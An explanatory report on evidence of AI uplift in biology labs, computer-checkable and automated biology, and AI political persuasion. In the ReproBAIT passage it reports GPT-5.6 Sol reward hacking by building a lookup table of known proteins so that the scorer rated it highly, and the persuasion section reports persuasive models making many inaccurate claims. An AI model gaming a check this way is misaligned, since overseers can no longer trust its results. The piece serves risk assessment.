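Testing whether AI helps someone in a biology laboratory takes people, equipment and weeks of work, so there is much less evidence than for hacking. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from one trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. Novices with AI were no more likely to complete the work than novices without it, and researchers still disagree about why.

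### 153 novices and eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that normally catch dangerous requests switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

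Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total, to work on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. Together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a low-risk virus that can't replicate on its own. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

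Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
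| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The *P* value for the last row is 0.759. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time, so the result gives no reason to think AI helped people finish.

The trial is only limited evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people finished. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

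The result also depended on a few unusually able people. If success at cloning and at virus production were unrelated, only 2% or 3% of each group would have managed both. The share who completed all three core tasks was nearly twice that in the AI group and about three times that in the internet group. This suggests that the same people tended to succeed at everything, and that the number of them in each group was due to chance.

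### Signs of help on the way

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (*P* = 0.059), and the difference there was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence that AI helped, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

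Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the fact to make up for the low completion rates, so it is better treated as a prediction for the next trial than as a finding of this one.

Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while people in the internet group became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work conveys skills such as sterile technique better than text does. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped a model identify what was going wrong.

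### What 77 forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

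| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but mainly because they overestimated novices. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, which is close to the pooled estimate of a 1.32-fold increase for the core tasks, whereas the superforecasters expected the rate to double. But there were only 17 virologists, so their median could easily have been different.

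The results only slightly changed the forecasters' views of the danger. The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

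They expected slow progress from then on. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions deserve some caution because, as Parry and colleagues point out, AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

### Why a written answer is easier than an experiment

The forecasters had good reason to expect more from AI, because it was already doing very well on written tests. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

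Novices with AI also do well on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of questions and tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for a ratio of odds, and 4.16 seems to be one too, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5, which is still a large effect. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

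The novices with AI had no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem, where they scored 0.53 and the internet group scored 0.58. Both groups had received the published paper the problem was based on, which suggests that much of AI's help on the other sets came from finding information. But the comparison is weak because part of the instructions was missing by mistake and some models refused to answer.

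The length of a real experiment can't by itself explain why AI helped less in the laboratory, because gains compound when AI improves every step of a long task, as they did for exploits. If AI raised the success rate at each of five steps from 60% to 70%, the share of people who finished would rise from 8% to 17%. The trial found no sign of such a gain in completed work, so AI probably did nothing useful or gave bad advice at some steps.

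A novice using AI in a laboratory has to judge whether its advice is right, carry it out, and often wait for the experiment to fail before discovering a mistake. Even then, the novice may not be able to tell whether the plan was bad or the work was clumsy. On a written test, the answer is the end product and can be checked against an answer key. Benchmarks also supply questions that experts wrote in precise technical language, whereas novices in a laboratory have to think of the questions themselves.

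People don't make full use of AI's knowledge even on tasks that need no laboratory work. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than the people using them. So part of the disappointing result in the Active Site trial may be due to how people use AI and have little to do with their laboratory skill.

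Other tests in real laboratories look more favourable to AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI found AI helped non-experts write feasible protocols for recovering a virus, and that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But their success counts as uplift only if it exceeds what similar people manage without AI, and 55% of Active Site's internet group completed cell culture without it.

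A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US made that comparison with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They had three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. A gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if AI had no effect. After a second attempt, the totals were four and two. (The paper gives three for the group without AI, but its own counts add up to two.) Experts helped people who got stuck, which also makes the result harder to interpret.

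### The reanalysis of November 2026

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why AI had not helped more. They focused on molecular cloning, the only task at which the AI group did worse. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a list and decide how to join them, a step they could do entirely on a computer.

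This step looked easy in the original analysis, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most people failed because they lacked practical skill.

But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers redid the count based on what each person did in their last attempt.

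| Molecular cloning in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Requested the right fragments, among others (original count) | 56 |
| Used the right fragments (new count) | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the lab work itself may have been 41%. This is an upper limit, because people who chose a good design may also have been better at practical work. If everyone who chose a bad design would have failed even with a good one, the rate for all who requested materials would be 20%. The true figure is probably between the two.

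Sixty-five people in the AI group failed at cloning. Seventeen never requested materials, 31 used a design that could not work, and 17 had a workable design but still didn't succeed. Nearly half the failures therefore involved a mistake unrelated to manual skill. The models caused at least some of these mistakes, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that they often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also reported that the models frequently got DNA sequences and materials wrong.

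The reanalysis can't show whether AI gave worse advice than the internet did, because these counts cover only the AI group. The original paper found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but it used the counting method that turned out to be too generous.

Rodriguez and colleagues also say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had used a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. If completion of all three core tasks rose in the same proportion, it would increase from 5% to about 11%, the level that the forecasters expected in 2030. This estimate assumes the most favourable success rate at the bench, but it leaves out any improvement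 in the models' help with the other tasks.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people had taken the trial to confirm that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, because a novice with perfect instructions would still lack the practical skill to follow them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review published in September, similarly concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. The trial is an important part of its evidence, and the reanalysis appeared two months too late to be included.

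Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, they think, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. To show how common those skills are, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that US institutions awarded in 2022.

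Most of those graduates had teachers and well-run laboratories, which a lone attacker would lack. Still, the trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. Cell culture was supposed to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. The low completion rate for the full set of core tasks doesn't contradict them, because 156 hours is about four weeks of full-time work and they allow weeks or months for learning to follow a procedure.

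SecureBio's staff wrote one of the three sources that express the most concern about novices, the article on tacit knowledge, and helped to write the other two, the reanalysis and the computer-based study. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. However, the count of workable designs is based on the participants' notebooks and doesn't depend on anyone's general view of tacit knowledge.

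The two sides disagree mostly about which skills an attacker would need, and the trial can't settle that. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, chose a virus that is generally simpler to make than influenza, and let people attempt some tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. It was harder in other ways, because participants had to work alone and could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions.

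People with some training may also be a greater concern than complete novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training could gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and spot poor answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but everyone in their trial had very little experience.

### Helping people and learning biology

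The verifiability argument is about how fast models improve, but the trial measured how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices. A single trial can't measure a rate of improvement. It also can't show how capable the models were in biology, since they may have been able to answer many questions that novices never thought to ask. The weak result is therefore consistent with the forecast that biology lags behind hacking, but also with models improving quickly at biology and novices making poor use of them.

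Righetti warns that trials like this one may underestimate AI because participants can be slow to learn how to use it well, and other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But he points out that the trial still suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

The reanalysis comes closer to testing the forecast. It reports an improvement between 2025 and 2026, including on a step where a computer can check whether a chosen design would produce the intended DNA. The verifiability argument predicts rapid progress on such a step. But the comparison doesn't include practical skills, and the newer models' generally better reasoning could also explain the improvement.

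The trial is an example of how expensive checking is in biology. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to get nine completions of the core tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution to AISI's hardest hacking range cost $168. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a hacking trial with human novices would also be expensive. But a developer can train a hacking model without human participants, and nobody can yet do that for the full range of laboratory work, though automated laboratories can handle some of it.

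As of early December 2026, no known study had repeated the trial with newer models, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. A repeat of the same size might be inconclusive. For example, if AI now raised completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to 11%, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

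## Biology that can be checked by computer or by automated laboratories

Active Site's trial took eight weeks, but some biological work gives results much sooner. A program can score a protein design without anyone making the protein, and a robot can run and measure hundreds of simple reactions in a day. If easy checking drives progress, models should improve at these tasks before they master laboratory work as a whole.

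### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Checks are fastest for work done entirely on a computer. Biologists use specialised AI models to design proteins and other molecules, and some developers keep the code private to protect their business or prevent misuse. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio published a test of whether general coding agents could rebuild such models from published descriptions.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) had agents try to rebuild three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape, RFdiffusion3 generates new protein shapes, and an unnamed closed-source tool designs small molecules. Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. It had 12 hours on one graphics processor, with no internet access, and could measure its progress as it worked. At the end, a program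 on a separate machine scored the rebuilt tool.

The table shows average scores over three attempts with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

| Agent | Molecule design | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

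A score above 100% doesn't mean the agent built a better tool, because the agents optimized for one measure and the original developers had wider aims. Still, the original ProteinMPNN code reached only 89% when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours, so Opus 5 made better use of the limited time. An average attempt at ProteinMPNN cost $19.22. The original RFdiffusion3 code scored zero in 12 hours, so the low scores on that tool may be partly due to the time limit.

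GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score on RFdiffusion3 by reward hacking. It built a lookup table of known protein shapes instead of training a model to generate new ones, and the automatic scoring did not distinguish between the two. Opus 5's two best attempts, which scored about 60%, were also doubtful. Almost all their proteins lacked a common structural element that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100 proteins, and shapes without it may be easier to score well on. A computer check in biology can therefore be fast and still give high scores to work that doesn't accomplish the intended task.

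The results suggest that coding skill carries over into biology, since these were general agents and Muthupandiyan and colleagues expect them to improve without training aimed at rebuilding tools. The agents may have succeeded partly from memory. In 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022, an AI judge found signs that agents recalled details they had not been given. It found such signs in only 3 of 24 attempts at the closed-source tool, whose code the agents are unlikely to have seen, although that task was easy enough for every agent to score close to 100%.

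*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains why this matters for misuse. Biosecurity researchers used to treat chatbots, which could help novices, separately from biological AI models, which could help experts do more. A coding agent that can build or modify those biological models weakens that separation. It also weakens safeguards that rely on keeping a tool's code private.

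Newer models have probably improved at this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives scores of 77.9% to 106.6% across the ReproBAIT tasks for a version of the model without biology safeguards. If RFdiffusion3 was one of those tasks, even the lowest score is higher than Opus 5's best on it. But the scores alone don't rule out that the model used another lookup table.

These checks are quick because laboratories did the slow work of determining the structures of the proteins in the training data years ago. The checks also measure only a stand-in for what biologists want, since a chemically valid molecule may do nothing useful in a cell. The agents used the scores to train new biological tools but learned nothing lasting from them themselves.

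### Reading results and choosing the next experiment

The known result of a finished experiment can also serve as an answer key for fast checking. OpenAI used past experiments this way in BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that it published in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks built from published figures may miss.

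DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the tasks came from real experiments and that OpenAI prepared them with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. Models had to interpret images of gels, bacterial colonies and cells, as well as instrument readings. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7%, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its mistakes were basic, such as missing some colonies and counting empty spots as colonies, which made its count about 12% too high.

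People had already done all the physical work, so marking an answer required no new experiment. OpenAI used the tasks as a test, but a developer could train a model on similar ones, though the difficulty would be finding enough of them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another OpenAI test, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. To make sure the answers weren't already public, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

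Choosing the next step is harder to grade than interpreting a result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had to choose its next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they often had the necessary knowledge.

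This matches the forecast, but the criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, and another choice might have worked just as well. Checking this would require running the experiment, so some of the agents' apparent errors may have been reasonable decisions that nobody tested.

### GPT-5 and a cloning experiment

In December 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method of molecular cloning and received the results of its choices. OpenAI ran the experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, using harmless DNA. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) says OpenAI chose this task partly because the goal was clear and each round took only one or two days.

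The main check was the number of bacterial colonies compared with the standard method. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants, scientists tested them, and the best results went into the next prompt, for a total of 44 reactions. GPT-5 also suggested 13 ways to improve a later step, in which bacteria take up the DNA, and the scientists tested those in a single round. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard method, and DNA sequencing confirmed them.

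Most of that gain came from a one-off suggestion rather than from repeated feedback. The best of the 13 one-off suggestions improved efficiency 36-fold, while the change developed over five rounds of feedback improved it 2.6-fold by itself. Checking was still essential for finding which suggestion worked. But GPT-5's training seems to have helped more than the feedback it received during the experiment, at least on this task.

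The check was also noisy. The first screen measured each reaction only once, and many of the best eight did less well when the scientists tested them again. A result that was good by chance could therefore influence later rounds. Training on the results would have had the same problem, but OpenAI gave GPT-5 the results in its prompts instead of training the model on them.

### Automated laboratories

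Scientists did the bench work in that experiment, but OpenAI's partners also built a robot that could carry out a cloning procedure written in plain English. The newer of two methods worked 2.39 times as well as the standard one when people ran the comparison, and 2.13 times as well when the robot ran it. The robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did, but its results ranked the methods correctly. That may be enough for a verifier, whose main job is to identify the better attempt rather than to get the highest yield.

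A larger project connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The laboratory judged each mixture by measuring fluorescence. According to OpenAI, a program first rejected any experiment that the machines couldn't physically perform, and the laboratory sent its results back to GPT-5 for the next round. Scientific American reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the protein's cost by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark.

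Real rates from these projects can replace some of the assumptions in the first section's comparison. The table shows how long each setting would take to score 5.3 million attempts, the number in DeepSeek's training run. The second row uses the chemistry experiments in AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark that DeepTech also covers. Each experiment took about 11 minutes of machine time.

| Setting | Scored attempts a day | Time for 5.3 million |
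|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 cloning experiment, by hand | about 6 | about 2,400 years |
| Two automated chemistry instruments | about 250 | about 58 years |
| Ginkgo's automated laboratory | about 600 | about 24 years |
| Hacking, 1,000 copies at three hours each (assumed) | 8,000 | 1.8 years |

Automation greatly reduces biology's disadvantage, and a developer could reduce it further by buying more machines. A useful training run might also need far fewer attempts than DeepSeek's. But the comparison makes Ginkgo's laboratory look better than it should in one respect, because its 36,000 tests were all variations on one reaction. A model trained on them might become very good at that reaction and learn little about the rest of biology.

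Simulation would be cheaper than building more laboratories, but it can be a poor substitute. In AI Scientists' Last Exam, seven models searched for chemical mixtures with particular properties, both in simulation and on real instruments. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 on the instruments. In some runs, the organisers introduced a hidden error in how the equipment measured liquids. Models recovered in 12 of the 20 affected runs, but the model that was best at finding mixtures did not recover in any of its three attempts. Another model, Claude, detected a change but kept mixing old data with new until the last round.

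AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and described in *Nature* in 2026, handles a wider range of work. Its AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA, then sequenced the DNA to recover it. Comparing the recovered message with the original gives a very clear check on the result. In another demonstration, the system improved DNA synthesis. A simulation tests the instrument code before each run, but only for execution errors.

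Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no cells or animals. The person requesting an experiment may need less tacit knowledge, but somebody with expertise still has to keep the laboratory working.

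In these projects, results mostly guided a model that had already been trained. Some companies want to use results for training too. DeepTech reports that Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is trying to improve models with data from autonomous laboratories, including the failures that scientists rarely publish. The company raised $300 million in September 2025. If it succeeds, physical experiments would provide feedback for training, as software tests already do for coding.

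### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

Researchers can sometimes check a biological design by testing it on living organisms. In 2025, a team from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, and Stanford University used AI models trained on genomes to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They tested nearly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

Researchers did the laboratory work themselves, testing whether each design could infect its host bacteria and multiply in them. This test usually takes a day or less because bacteria grow quickly, but making the DNA for each design takes longer. The researchers used the results to identify the working designs, not to retrain the model.

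A success rate of about 5% was good enough here because the researchers could test hundreds of candidates. It would be useless if each test took months. The result therefore depended on quick testing as well as on the model's skill, and it is hard to say how far either would apply to a virus with a more complicated host.

### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* uses the Bio Capabilities Index to track how fast AI's biological skill is growing, which individual experiments can't show. The index is a single score from several benchmarks, including questions about laboratory problems and tests of writing code for laboratory machines. It has risen clearly over successive generations of models, but some newer models score below their predecessors because the index penalizes them for refusing dangerous questions.

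A reader objected under the post that the index combines tests done on a computer, whereas a biological threat has to be made in a physical laboratory, and asked how a higher score would show that a non-expert had become more dangerous there. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also examines the gap between such tests and an estimate of real risk. The Active Site trial gives the objection some support, since the models scored high on written tests but gave novices no measurable benefit.

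The index is still useful as a warning that the knowledge and planning parts of biology are improving. It can't be used to test whether hacking skill grows faster, because a rise in a combined score can't be converted into doublings of task length. Progress is also uneven across biology. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology troubleshooting, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. It saw no distinct jump in biological ability overall.

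### Bottlenecks that faster checking would leave

Faster checks would help most where many small variations are possible and a single measurement shows which is best, as in the cloning and protein experiments. They would also help a model learn why experiments fail, provided the laboratory recorded enough about each failure. Automation could then do much of the manual work that held novices back, at least for people with access to an automated laboratory.

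Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle. Even in OpenAI's small cloning experiment, reactions that needed chemicals the laboratory didn't have were postponed to later rounds. When a model chooses a better experiment, someone still has to obtain and prepare the materials for it, and suppliers and laboratory operators can refuse to help.

Some biological processes are also slow, and a robot that measures cells around the clock doesn't make them grow faster. The effects of a drug or disease on a whole animal or person may take weeks or years to appear, and results from cells in a dish often fail to predict them. The bacteriophages avoided this problem because their entire host was a single cell that divides within an hour. No quick and harmless test can show how severe an illness a human pathogen would cause or how well it would spread between people, so a model would have no comparable reward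 signal to learn from.

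## Training AI to persuade: political messages and phishing

Researchers can test persuasion far more easily than they can test a pathogen. They ask someone's opinion, let an AI model argue the other side for ten minutes, and ask again. The result is quick, but it is a poor guide to what that person will think in six months or how they will vote. Fraud gives much clearer feedback, because a criminal finds out whether the victim clicked or paid.

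### What a persuader can measure

The table ranks five possible measures of success. The ratings are judgements.

| Outcome | Time until known | Noise | Closeness to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer after a conversation | Minutes | High | Low: the change may fade or never affect behaviour |
| Survey answer weeks or months later | Weeks to months | High, and some people drop out | Medium |
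| Vote | Months to years | Very high: the ballot is secret and much else affects it | High |
| Click on a link | Minutes to days | Low to medium: a missing click may mean an unread message | Medium: the first step of many frauds |
| Payment | Days to months | Low | High: in fraud, the payment is the harm |

Opinion surveys are noisy because people differ, and because the same person may answer differently from one day to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

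n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the difference between the groups. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 2-point shift takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people per group. A 1-point shift takes 9,800. Researchers can reduce these numbers by also asking the question before the conversation. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, detecting the 2-point shift takes about 880 people per group, whereas one run is enough to show whether an exploit works.

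### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, with 76,977 participants. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The table shows how much several changes added to the average shift in agreement.

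| Change | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasion: open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same method: leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

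Model size mattered less than training and instructions. The average condition shifted opinions by 9.4 points, and doubling that through size alone would take close to a million times as much computing. That estimate may be too low, because the leading companies' own models showed no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. An earlier paper on single written messages, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, also found that added size helped less and less.

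The most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims, many of them wrong. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Across all experiments, 81% of claims were accurate.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the larger British experiments, tailoring also added little, but conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

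### Voters, debaters and fundraisers

Opinions about candidates moved less than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot argued for a candidate in a national election, including one with 2,306 Americans. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that the chatbot moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points, and roughly one in ten people changed how they said they would vote.

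David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that the American effect was small but substantially larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and the researchers measured voting intentions rather than actual votes.

Some issues are easier to shift opinion on than others, which distorts these numbers, but comparing AI with people avoids that problem. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 short online debates in which 900 people faced either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and similar details. GPT-4 with those details raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human who didn't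 have them. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be chance.

This evidence for personalisation is weaker than it first looked. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) revised the *P* value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details from 0.04 to 0.07, which is not statistically significant.

The human opponents in that study were ordinary participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues beforehand. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the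 coaching, AI still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 with the limits. So AI's advantage seems to come from recalling and writing down a lot of information quickly, an ability models learn largely from text. These models beat experts without special practice at persuading people.

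This counts against the idea that a skill without a good check must lag. Persuasion was already above expert level in written conversations, although it was forecast to trail. But the forecast is about growth, and there is little sign that persuasion is growing fast. The newer GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 12 points in the 2025 experiments, and the models that faced the debaters roughly a year later averaged about 14. By comparison, hacking time horizons would have grown almost sixfold in a year at the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026.

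Both comparisons have limitations. The later experiments used different issues, which the debaters picked because they expected to argue them well, and the AI was always told to provide information. Opinion shifts also can't keep doubling, because the scale ends at 100 and some people won't change their minds. A time horizon has no such ceiling, so slow growth in opinion shifts may partly reflect limits on how far people can be persuaded.

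### Lasting opinions and actual behaviour

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Anyone training a model to produce lasting change would therefore have to wait months to measure an effect of about 2 points, which takes thousands of people to detect.

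Behaviour is closer to the harm and sometimes quicker to observe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a short conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. Signing meant entering their name and email address on a separate website.

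The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. For example, telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. If this holds generally, a developer who trained a model on survey answers could make it better at changing opinions without making it better at getting people to act.

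But the evidence for that is weaker than one would expect with 14,779 participants, because the researchers looked for a relationship by comparing average effects across 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight conditions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The strategies' effects on signatures also differed little, ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

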